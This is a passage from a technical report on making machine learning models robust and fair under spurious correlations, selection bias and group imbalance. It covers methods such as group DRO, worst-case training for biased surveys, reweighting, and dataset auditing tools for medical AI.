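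Part of its advantage comes from the images used for refitting. Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation set, which has about 1,200 images and is used for choosing settings. It should therefore contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared refitting on training and validation images, using their own network. Refitting its last layer on balanced training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, while refitting on validation images gave 92.5%. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the two results differed by only 1.8 points.

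### How far a developer can do without group labels

Group labels take a lot of work, because someone has to inspect every example for the feature that might mislead the model. Error upweighting and last-layer retraining don't need group labels for the training set, but they still use them in the validation set. The table lists published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, most of them collected by Wang and colleagues. The experiments used different set-ups, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

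| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% |
| XRM with group DRO | No | No | 88.1% |
| Error upweighting | No | To choose settings | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | To refit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% |
| ProME | No | To refit the last layer and choose settings | 93.1% |
| Balanced subsampling | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% |
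| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% |

Using the labels to choose settings has a large effect. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for error upweighting by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. Across four benchmarks, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10 and 24 points for the methods that Idrissi and colleagues tested.

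Few labels are enough if the validation set is balanced. Error upweighting still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number. But those 119 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size from the training data. A developer who can't create rare cases would therefore need to label about 1,200 randomly sampled images to find as many.

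XRM infers the groups from the training data and is the only method in the table that improves on ordinary training without any group labels. ProME, the newest method in this comparison as of August 2026, also infers groups. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the features of each class and scores every image by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other's. It then splits the images at the median score and penalises differences in performance between the two halves. In a check on Waterbirds test images, birds on mismatched backgrounds made up 68% of the low-scoring half and 1% of the other. Finally, ProME refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-labelled validation images and keeps the best.

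On Waterbirds, the inferred groups seem to contribute little to the final result. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, whose worst-group accuracies ranged from 69% to 81%. After refitting, all four scored between 90.3% and 91.6%, and the version with no penalty between the halves did about as well as the standard one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the step that uses group labels. ProME had a clearer advantage on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where it reached 78.7%, compared with 72.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

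Group labels can also be imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues retrained on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to tables, which hold most records about people. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of those examples, its accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% for the worst one. Kim and colleagues estimated groups by clustering similar examples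 within each class, then used group DRO to adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters. For a typical case from a small group, the share of weight the model placed on examples from that group then rose from 23% to 56%. The method also raised average worst-group accuracy on US income data, a more realistic test than the simulation.

### When the minority group itself changes

All of these methods assume that the few minority examples are typical of their group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when those examples are atypical. In Waterbirds, they limited the waterbirds on land to waterfowl for training and seabirds for testing. In CelebA, they limited the smallest group, blond men, to those without glasses for training and those with glasses for testing.

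| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| New method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

Progressive data expansion starts with a group-balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA data but lost 34.7 percentage points when the blond men changed. The size of this drop is uncertain because the method's results on the changed data had a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs. Group DRO lost nearly 30 points.

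The new method extends group DRO to account for changes within each group as well as changes in the mixture of groups. During training, it shifts each image's internal features in the direction that most increases the loss, by a distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the image's group. Smaller groups get larger shifts because a few images are a less reliable guide to the rest of the group. The method did better than the others on the changed data, but it still lost 18 points on CelebA.

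Oddly, two methods did better on Waterbirds after the change. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds in the original data set. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original task, so the change did make the task harder. The correction added 3.5 points, more than the 0.2 points that separate ProME from last-layer retraining. Label errors can matter more than the choice between the leading methods, even in a benchmark built by researchers.

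### Which examples to collect

A developer who can collect more data has to decide how to divide it between groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found that many unequal mixtures work about as well as equal numbers. In their theoretical model, equal shares gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%. Of the more than 100,000 mixtures they evaluated in the model, the best tenth all reached at least about 91.8%. Networks trained on 343 mixtures of each of four data sets showed a similar pattern.

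Pan and colleagues also calculate which change to the current mixture would raise average accuracy fastest, using separate estimates of how easily the network can recognise the true feature and the misleading one. The best change isn't always a step towards equal shares. In one test on a variant of Waterbirds, repeating images until the groups were equal barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating images to reach the calculated mixture raised it to 54.1%. This was a favourable case, because the researchers had chosen a starting point where the two approaches differed.

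The same test is less informative about discarding images, because the paper's two figures for equal groups can't both be right. It lists an average accuracy of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, but an average can't be lower than the lowest value it averages. Another limitation is that the calculation aims to improve the average across groups. It also improved the worst group in these experiments, but Pan and colleagues have no general proof that it always will.

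### From birds to people

Waterbirds can show whether a method reduces reliance on a known shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues question whether it poses a realistic problem, since 224 images are enough to do well on it. The dataset also leaves out several difficulties that arise with people.

In Waterbirds, the background is clearly irrelevant to the type of bird. But a patient's age may be misleading in one hospital's records and still be medically useful, so a developer can't simply train a model to ignore it. Liu and colleagues point out that developers also have to know about a shortcut before they can define groups around it, which is difficult when the shortcut is a faint mark on a medical scan.

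Wrong labels are a more serious problem for group DRO than for training that minimizes average loss. If assessors have marked down qualified women, a model that rates those women correctly will have a high loss on their records. Group DRO then gives the group more weight, which pushes the model to reproduce the assessors' ratings.

Some groups are also harder to predict, even with correct labels. Suppose group A's loss is 0.1, and group B's loss can't fall below 0.6 because B's outcomes depend on events that nobody recorded. With equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$, group B will have more than 99% of the weight after 100 updates. Group A's loss could then rise to almost 0.6 without changing the largest loss. Unlike a strict equality constraint, group DRO never rewards making A worse off, but it does nothing to prevent it.

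People also belong to many groups at once. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, based on which identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Liu and colleagues could not apply group DRO to these directly, so they merged them into four, based on whether a comment mentions any of the identities and whether it is toxic. Making each combination of characteristics its own group also avoids the overlap, but it leaves fewer examples in each group. A data set the size of Waterbirds, divided into 64 groups, would have an average of 75 examples per group, and some groups could be empty. Group DRO can't protect a group that has no examples or that nobody thought to define, so a developer who doesn't know why people are missing from the data needs a different kind of guarantee.

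## A health survey with unknown selection

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody recorded, so a developer can't always define the groups that group DRO needs. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, studied this problem with the Household Pulse Survey, which the US Census Bureau started in April 2020 to track the effects of the pandemic. The survey runs online, and only 2% to 10% of the people contacted respond. They used answers from 2021 to train models that predict a person's score on a 12-point scale of anxiety and depression, and tested the models on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate.

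The two surveys had produced very different estimates. *Symptoms of Anxiety or Depressive Disorder and Use of Mental Health Care* (Vahratian, Blumberg and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression in the online survey rose from 36.4% to 41.5% between August 2020 and February 2021. *Estimated Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Clinically Significant Anxiety and Depression* (Kessler, Ruhm and colleagues, 2022) used the telephone survey and estimated 12.4% for March to December 2020, barely above the 12.1% for the same months of 2017 to 2019. Differences between the two measures account for part of the gap. But in early 2019, before the pandemic, an online panel had already produced a rate of serious mental illness nearly three times the official estimate.

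### Why weighting by recorded traits is not enough

Suppose 10,000 people share the same age, sex, income and other recorded traits, and 1,000 of them are distressed. If 9% of the distressed people respond and 3% of the others do, the data will contain 90 distressed people and 270 others. A quarter of the respondents will be distressed, compared with a tenth of the population.

Census figures might show that this group is under-represented and that each respondent should count double. The weighted totals are then 180 distressed and 540 not distressed, so the estimated rate of distress is still a quarter. The weights correct the size of the group but not the mix of people within it. Giving distressed people a smaller weight than the others would correct the mix, but that requires knowing how common distress is, which the survey was meant to measure.

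Kessler and colleagues describe an online consumer survey from April 2020 that matched the population on basic demographic and geographic traits, yet implied that serious mental illness had increased eightfold since 2018. They suggest that its respondents may have differed psychologically from the public.

### A limit on unexplained selection

Sahoo and colleagues assume that the unrecorded part of the selection has a limit. Let $S=1$ mean that a person responds, $X$ their recorded traits and $Y$ their score. Conditional Γ-biased sampling requires, for every $x$ and $y$,

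$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(S=1\mid X=x,\,Y=y)}{\Pr(S=1\mid X=x)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

The ratio compares people with the same recorded traits, so those traits can affect the response rate by any amount, as long as every kind of person sometimes responds. In the example above, the average response rate is 3.6%. Distressed people respond at 2.5 times that rate and the others at 0.83 times, so the condition holds if Γ is at least 2.5. Ordinary weighting assumes that Γ is 1, meaning that the score has no effect on who responds among people with the same traits.

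By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a score's frequency in the population to its frequency in the data is the inverse of the ratio above, so it also lies between 1/Γ and Γ. Finding the worst possible population therefore means choosing weights in that range, with an average of 1, that make the model's average loss as high as possible. The solution gives weight Γ to the largest losses and 1/Γ to the rest. If a share $s$ of the data gets the larger weight, then

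$$s\,\Gamma+(1-s)\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

For Γ = 2, the worst case gives weight 2 to the third of outcomes with the highest loss and weight 1/2 to the rest. Suppose that, among respondents with certain traits, a model's loss is 0.9 for a third and 0.1 for the others. Its average loss for this group is 0.9/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.37 on the data and 2 × 0.9/3 + 1/2 × 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.63 in the worst case.

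An example with response rates shows that the definition allows this. In a group of 1,500 people with those traits, 1,000 might have the high loss and respond at a rate of 3%, while the other 500 have the low loss and respond at 12%. The data would then contain 30 people with the high loss and 60 with the low loss, which gives the one-third share. The average response rate would be 6%, so the two groups' rates are half and double the average. Γ = 2 therefore permits a fourfold difference in response rates between people who look identical in the records.

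The paper's formula places the cut-off at the Γ/(Γ+1) quantile of the losses, which for Γ = 2 also leaves the worst third above it. One equation in the proof swaps the shares above and below the cut-off. As printed, that equation would give double weight to the worst two thirds, so the weights would average 1.5 instead of 1.

### A loss function for the worst case

A developer can't search through every population that meets the condition. Sahoo and colleagues avoid the search with a result that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for measuring financial risk. They replace the ordinary loss $L$ with

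$$L_{\text{RU}}=\frac{1}{\Gamma}L+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)a+\Big(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\max(L-a,\,0),$$

where $a$ is a threshold that training chooses along with the prediction. Losses above the threshold count at rate Γ and losses below it at rate 1/Γ. The middle term stops training from simply raising the threshold until nothing exceeds it. For the losses of 0.9 and 0.1 with Γ = 2, the average works out as follows:

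| Threshold $a$ | Average of the new loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

The lowest value of this average is the worst-case loss calculated above, so choosing predictions and thresholds together to minimise the average gives the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

The threshold has to vary with a person's traits, so Sahoo and colleagues trained two neural networks at once. One predicts the score and the other predicts the threshold, both from the same 44 traits of the respondent and their state. After each batch of 20,000 respondents, the algorithm computes the new loss and adjusts both networks. Networks that memorise their training data would have no large losses left to reweight, the problem Sagawa and colleagues had with Waterbirds. Sahoo and colleagues therefore trained for at most 20 passes through the data and kept the version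 with the lowest new loss on held-out online responses.

A flexible network can make the best worst-case prediction for each combination of traits separately, so it doesn't matter how common each combination is in the target population. A linear model has to compromise between different kinds of people, so it also needs the usual weights for recorded traits.

### Results on the telephone survey

As Γ increased, the models' error rose on the online survey. On the telephone survey, it fell at first, then rose when Γ became too large. This happened with both linear models and neural networks. For the networks, adding weights for recorded traits made little difference, as the theory predicts.

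A simpler version with one threshold for everyone did worse on the telephone survey at every value of Γ. Like group DRO, it can give most of the weight to people whose scores are hard to predict. Sahoo and colleagues found the same difference in the records of 19,571 intensive-care patients, which they resampled so that some lengths of stay were too common. Raising Γ steadily lowered the main method's error on the original patients, while the single-threshold version improved only modestly.

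The telephone survey is an imperfect standard. More than half of the people it contacted didn't respond. It also didn't use the 12-point scale in 2021, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated each person's score from how many days of poor mental health they reported, using a conversion based on 2018 answers from Guam and three states.

The result may also depend on a detail of the loss function. Suppose that among respondents with the same traits, 20% score 10 and 80% score 0, for an average of 2. With Γ = 2, between 10% and 40% of people with those traits in the population could score 10, so the true average could be anywhere from 1 to 4. A model trained for the worst case with squared error predicts 4. For the survey, Sahoo and colleagues used a Poisson loss, which is $\mu-y\ln\mu$ for a prediction $\mu$ and a score $y$. A model trained the same way with that loss predicts 1.

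The full Poisson formula has another term, $\ln(y!)$, which depends only on the true score. Ordinary training gives the same predictions with or without it, so developers usually leave it out. But it changes which respondents have the largest losses, and including it here moves the worst-case prediction from 1 to 4. Without the term, the method lowers any prediction above 1, which helps if the online survey overstates distress. Some of the improvement on the telephone survey may therefore come from leaving out the term.

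### Choosing Γ

Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation. The system's designer has to choose it without being able to estimate it from the biased data, because the same responses could come from a population with strong hidden selection or from one with none. A cautious choice makes predictions less accurate if hidden selection is actually weak. The table continues the example of scores of 0 and 10, using squared error. Ordinary training predicts 2, and worst-case training with Γ = 2 predicts 4.

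| True share scoring 10 | Error of ordinary prediction | Error of worst-case prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 |
| 20%, as in the data | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 28 | 24 |

Caution raises the error by a quarter if there is no hidden selection, and by 80% if the survey over-represents distressed people. Caution lowers the error only when the survey under-represents them, and by just 14% even in the extreme case.

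A developer can use other data to choose a reasonable range for Γ. With records from two hospitals, the developer can train on each, test on the other, and see which values of Γ help. If the distribution of traits in the target population is known, the developer can treat each recorded trait as if it were the unknown outcome, as Sahoo and colleagues propose. Suppose that among people who are otherwise alike, graduates are 1.5 times as common in the survey as in the population. Accounting for selection on education then requires a Γ of at least 1.5. The developer repeats this for every trait and uses the largest resulting value, or another high one.

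This comparison assumes that hidden selection is no stronger than selection on recorded traits, which is doubtful for a mental health survey if distress affects who answers. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) notes generally that such an analysis shows how much bias an assumption would produce but not how plausible the assumption is.

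The response rate gives another, weaker limit. Nobody can respond with a probability above 100%, so if 5% of people with certain traits respond, no score can be over-represented among those respondents by more than a factor of 20. At a 44% response rate, the factor is about 2.3. Under-representation has no such limit, because some people may never respond.

In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) object that parameters like Γ are "ad hoc" and propose a bound that doesn't need one. The developer must know some of the traits that affect selection and have their full distribution in the target population. For the other variables, population means and variances are enough. An algorithm uses these to identify which other recorded variables probably affected selection, then calculates the highest loss those variables could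 produce. In tests with simulated selection from a US health database, the bound was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for an estimate that only reweighted by the known traits.

Their method doesn't require choosing Γ, but it assumes that the training records include every cause of selection. It also assumes that the outcome isn't one of those causes. That second assumption fails if distress directly affects who answers a survey about distress.

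Worst-case training methods, such as group DRO, give more weight to large losses and therefore to wrong records. Methods that guard against corrupted data give large losses less weight. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can simply be "robust", because protecting it against one fault can make it more vulnerable to another.

### When the selection rates are known

Some survey designers set the selection rates themselves or can work them out. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, show how to combine several samples when the developer knows how each one favours some people over others. One sample might cover ages 18 to 50 and another ages 40 to 80. People in their forties appear in both, so the developer can use them to scale the samples against each other. Together the samples must cover the whole population. A model trained on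 the combined data then improves with sample size at about the same rate as one trained on unbiased data. They add that no method can offer a statistical guarantee without some understanding of how the selection worked.

The same rate of improvement can still hide the loss of information that large weights cause. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* measures this by the effective sample size, which for data divided into groups is

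$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/p_g},$$

where $p_g$ is a group's share of the data and $q_g$ its share of the target population. With 500 records, of which 1% come from a group that makes up half the population, the sum is about 25. Full weighting then leaves the equivalent of about 20 records.

A developer can reduce this loss by correcting only part of the imbalance. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) works this out for a linear regression with two groups. Bias is lowest when the weighted data match the target population, and variance is lowest when the data keep their original mixture, so the best weights lie between the two. In February 2026, Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, gave a formula for the share $\lambda$ of the total weight that the smaller group should get:

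$$\lambda^*=(1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}}+\gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{b}{a+b},\qquad b=C\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\Big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{target}}$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ are the group's shares of the target population and the training data, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ count the records from the two groups. The constant $a$ is larger when the groups need different models, and $C$ reflects how sensitive training is to individual records. If a group makes up 10% of the data and 50% of the population, $\gamma=0.5$ gives it 30% of the weight. As both groups grow, $b$ shrinks and the formula approaches full correction. If the same model is best for both groups, $a$ is zero and the formula leaves the data unweighted.

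Developers seldom know these constants, so Asiaee and Aryan choose $\gamma$ by testing eleven values on held-out data. Shrunken weights, like any group weights, work only if each group's records are typical of the group. They can't correct a survey that distressed people answer more often than others in the same group.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on the Adult income data and the COMPAS records. Every test set contained equal numbers from the two groups, and the accuracies are averages over 20 runs.

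| Training data | No weights | Full weights | Shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% women | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| COMPAS, 10% Black defendants | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Adult, 1% women, 200 records | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Adult, 1% women, 500 records | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Adult, 1% women, 1,000 records | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

When women made up 10% of the training data, the correction raised accuracy on Adult by only 0.3 percentage points, even though women were five times as common in the test data. The simplest explanation is that similar rules predict income for both sexes from the five features the model used. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' earlier finding that the gap between men and women in Adult hardly changed as long as a fifth of the women remained. On COMPAS, the correction raised accuracy by 1.6 points, and most of that gain came from full weighting.

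In the three smallest data sets, full weighting did worse than no weighting. Shrinking the weights recovered the loss but gained at most 0.2 points over no weighting, which is less than the variation between runs. The 200-record training set contained only two women, too few to learn much from with any choice of weights.

Asiaee and Aryan also argue that researchers should correct group shares before they measure how a fairness constraint affects accuracy. They trained models on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, 5% of them from women. A demographic parity constraint raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but using shrunken weights without the constraint raised it to 77.5%. The constraint had seemed to improve accuracy only because the baseline was trained on data with the wrong group shares.

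The argument is sound, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The table shows 82.3% accuracy for ordinary training on the same number of records with even fewer women. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everybody would be right about 79% of the time on a test set split equally by sex. All three models did worse than that, as did the fair model in the main Adult experiment, at 78.5%. Asiaee and Aryan use that 78.5% to calculate that parity lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. But predicting a low income for everybody also satisfies demographic parity perfectly, so the true loss can't be more than about 4 points.

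## Auditing medical images before training

Most of the methods tested on Waterbirds rely on a developer already knowing about the shortcut. G-AUDIT finds possible shortcuts in medical data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed it, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. *npj Digital Medicine* published the research in July 2026. In ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, senior researcher Mathias Unberath says the team started with the data because developers train models to predict well but have little control over which features the models use.

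### Utility and detectability

An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a model can read it from the input. G-AUDIT scores these two properties separately for every recorded attribute $A$, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label $Y$:

$$\text{utility}(A)=I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

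The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose two clinics each supply 50 photographs of skin lesions, of which 40 from the first clinic and 10 from the second show malignant lesions. Half of the lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, which gives the clinic a utility of 0.28. If half of each clinic's lesions were malignant, the utility would be zero. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by luck.

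To measure detectability, they train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the images into several parts and predict each part with a network trained on the others. If $\hat A$ stands for the predictions, then

$$\text{detectability}(A)=I(A;\hat A).$$

In the example, the clinic's detectability would be 1 if it could be predicted perfectly from the images, and 0 if the predictions were random guesses. A model can't use the clinic if the images contain no trace of it, however high the clinic's utility.

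A network can also predict an attribute for the wrong reason. In the example, a network that recognised cancer could predict "first clinic" for every malignant lesion and "second clinic" for every benign one, and it would be right 80% of the time even if the clinics' photographs were otherwise identical. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign images when the disease affects the data, as a tumour affects a photograph.

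This precaution would backfire for a task such as predicting deaths in intensive care, where the label results from the patient's condition. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general. Splitting the records by outcome would make the two falsely appear related, so the researchers use a single network in such cases.

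### The skin lesion audit

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images. They grouped its diagnoses as malignant or benign, left out images with missing attributes and resized the rest to the same dimensions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
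| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size can reveal which camera or clinic produced a picture, though neither causes cancer. The networks could still recover the original height and width after resizing, so the pictures must contain other traces of their source.

Age has the next-highest utility, but it may be a legitimate clue, since skin cancer is more common in older people. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful medical feature from a shortcut, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field.

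Measured by mutual information, image width was about five times as detectable as sex, but ordinary measures of prediction would have ranked the attributes differently. The networks' F1 score, a common measure of classifier performance, was 0.74 for sex and only 0.51 for width. Mutual information accounts for the fact that guesses about sex, which has two categories, are more often right by chance than guesses about width, which has many.

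### Estimating the worst case

A utility of 0.052 is hard to interpret on its own, so Drenkow and colleagues offer an optional calibration step:

1. They add an artificial mark, such as a watermark in a fixed position, that a network can always detect. At first the mark matches the diagnosis in every image.
2. They switch the mark in a growing share of images, which lowers its utility, and train a diagnostic model at each level.
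3. They test each model twice. In one test the mark is as reliable as it was in training, and in the other it is always wrong.

The difference between the two test results estimates the largest loss in performance that a real attribute of the same utility could cause. Both results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant image higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For the year and image size, the estimated loss was about 0.2. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, would mean that the model put 30% of such pairs in the wrong order instead of 10%.

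If half the lesions are malignant, a mark that agrees with the diagnosis in 63% of images has a utility of about 0.05. In the hostile test, the mark never agrees with the diagnosis. Moving a model to a new clinic would rarely reverse an association so completely, so the estimate doesn't predict what would happen there.

It isn't a strict upper limit either, because the calibration treats one attribute at a time. The year, height and width may each carry different information about an image's source, so together they could be more useful to a model than any one alone.

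The method also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues searched 5,201 passages from medical notes for shortcuts a model could use to recognise stigmatising language. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature readings. Such gaps may reflect a hospital's testing practices rather than how ill the patient was.

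### Why a zero for skin colour is not reassuring

The score of 0.000 means that skin colour was almost no help in predicting whether a lesion in this collection was malignant, so using it as a shortcut would have done little to improve a model's predictions. But this doesn't show that the model would recognise cancer on darker skin.

Suppose a collection has 9,900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and 20% of the lesions in each group are malignant. G-AUDIT would give skin colour a utility score of zero, just as it would if the groups were equal in size. But the model would have only 20 malignant examples on dark skin to learn from, compared with 1,980 on light skin.

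Utility is also low when a group is small, even if the conditions are more or less common in that group than in others. Ceccon and colleagues' experiments on missing people and wrong labels used photographs of skin conditions in which 14% of the people have dark skin. The recorded conditions appear in 19% of dark-skinned people and 28% of light-skinned people. By the formula above, skin type has a utility of about 0.004 before adjustment for chance. With groups of equal size, the same difference would give a utility about twice as high.

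Wrong labels can also hide a real connection between skin colour and diagnosis. For example, 30% of lesions on dark skin and 20% of those on light skin might be malignant. If doctors missed a third of the malignant lesions on dark skin but none on light skin, the records would show a rate of 20% for both groups, and the audit would find no connection.

Only testing a model on patients from each group can show how well it works for them. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Benčević and colleagues in which models outlined skin lesions. The overlap between the models' outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.904 for light skin and 0.744 for dark skin.

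G-AUDIT is also limited to recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest it would have found the chest drains that misled earlier X-ray models, but it could do so only if someone had recorded which patients had a drain.

Other tools inspect the internal features of a trained network, and they can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compared twelve such detectors on artificial data, and three of them reported a shortcut where none existed. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also made weak shortcuts easier to miss, because only five detected the faintest one.

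### Tools for shortages and misleading labels

AEquity, the method that Gulamali and colleagues used to compare cost and illness as labels for health needs, covers some of what G-AUDIT leaves out. It trains a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress each record and reconstruct it. It repeats this with samples of different sizes to estimate how many records a network needs to learn the patterns in a group. The estimate is a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of 1 between two groups means that learning one takes twice as many records as learning the other.

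If several labels are available, the developer first picks the one for which the groups' values are closest, then calculates a value for the groups combined. If the combined value is lower than each group's own value, the groups share patterns, and the developer should collect equal numbers from both. If combining the groups makes learning harder, their patterns differ, and the developer should collect more from the group with the higher value.

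Gulamali and colleagues used this advice to choose 30,000 chest X-rays for training. They report that the gap in AUC between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The table shows four of the nine findings.

| Finding | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
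| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Solid-looking lung tissue (consolidation) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The first three rows show gains for Black patients. In the last row, accuracy fell by about 0.04 for both groups, yet the paper reports this as a 29% reduction in bias. Mittelstadt and colleagues warned about this kind of levelling down.

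AEquity's advantage over collecting equal numbers from each group is also uncertain. Gulamali and colleagues compared the two approaches using a larger network. Following AEquity meant keeping the groups' natural proportions for four findings and favouring one group for the other five. Among those five, Black patients' AUC was clearly higher than with equal numbers for pneumonia (0.784 against 0.771) and clearly lower for atelectasis (0.840 against 0.846). The other three differences were within the margin of error.

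Another test used a US health survey of 47,261 people to predict deaths. Gulamali and colleagues report cutting the racial gap by up to 80%, partly by predicting death within five years instead of one. But the values they published are higher for white participants (7.0) than for Black participants (6.6). Under AEquity's rule, the extra records should therefore have come from white participants, but the researchers favoured Black participants.

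Ceccon and colleagues propose a broader summary, the Data Bias Profile. It measures representation, label bias and proxies separately, so that a developer can see which kind of fault is most likely. For proxies, it uses the proxy strength from their experiments, which is an AUC. They present the profile as a proof of concept and use it on popular research data sets to predict the risk of discrimination and whether a fairness method would help.

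The profile is easy to use because it needs no information from outside the data set. But the example of two worlds with the same data showed that records alone aren't enough to establish whether their labels are wrong. A high label-bias score is therefore a reason to have experts recheck some records, not proof of an error.

| Possible fault | G-AUDIT | AEquity | Data Bias Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
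| Too few records from a group | No | Yes, estimates whether more would help | Yes |
| A label that is less accurate for one group | No | Sometimes, if there are other labels to compare | Gives a warning sign |
| Features that reveal a person's group | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shortcut such as the camera | Yes, if recorded | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |

### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

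An audit describes one data set, but a model trained on it may be used in hospitals with different patients and equipment. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how such a change affects fairness, using six collections of chest X-rays from around the world and images of skin and eyes.

"The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization" showed that models used demographic information as a shortcut when diagnosing disease. Correcting for this shortcut during training closed the gaps between groups on new images from the same source, but the corrected models were not reliably the fairest on images from elsewhere. Models whose internal features revealed less about patients' demographics were often fairer on those images. This fits Jones and Glocker's argument that removing group information can help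 only if that information becomes less useful for prediction after deployment.

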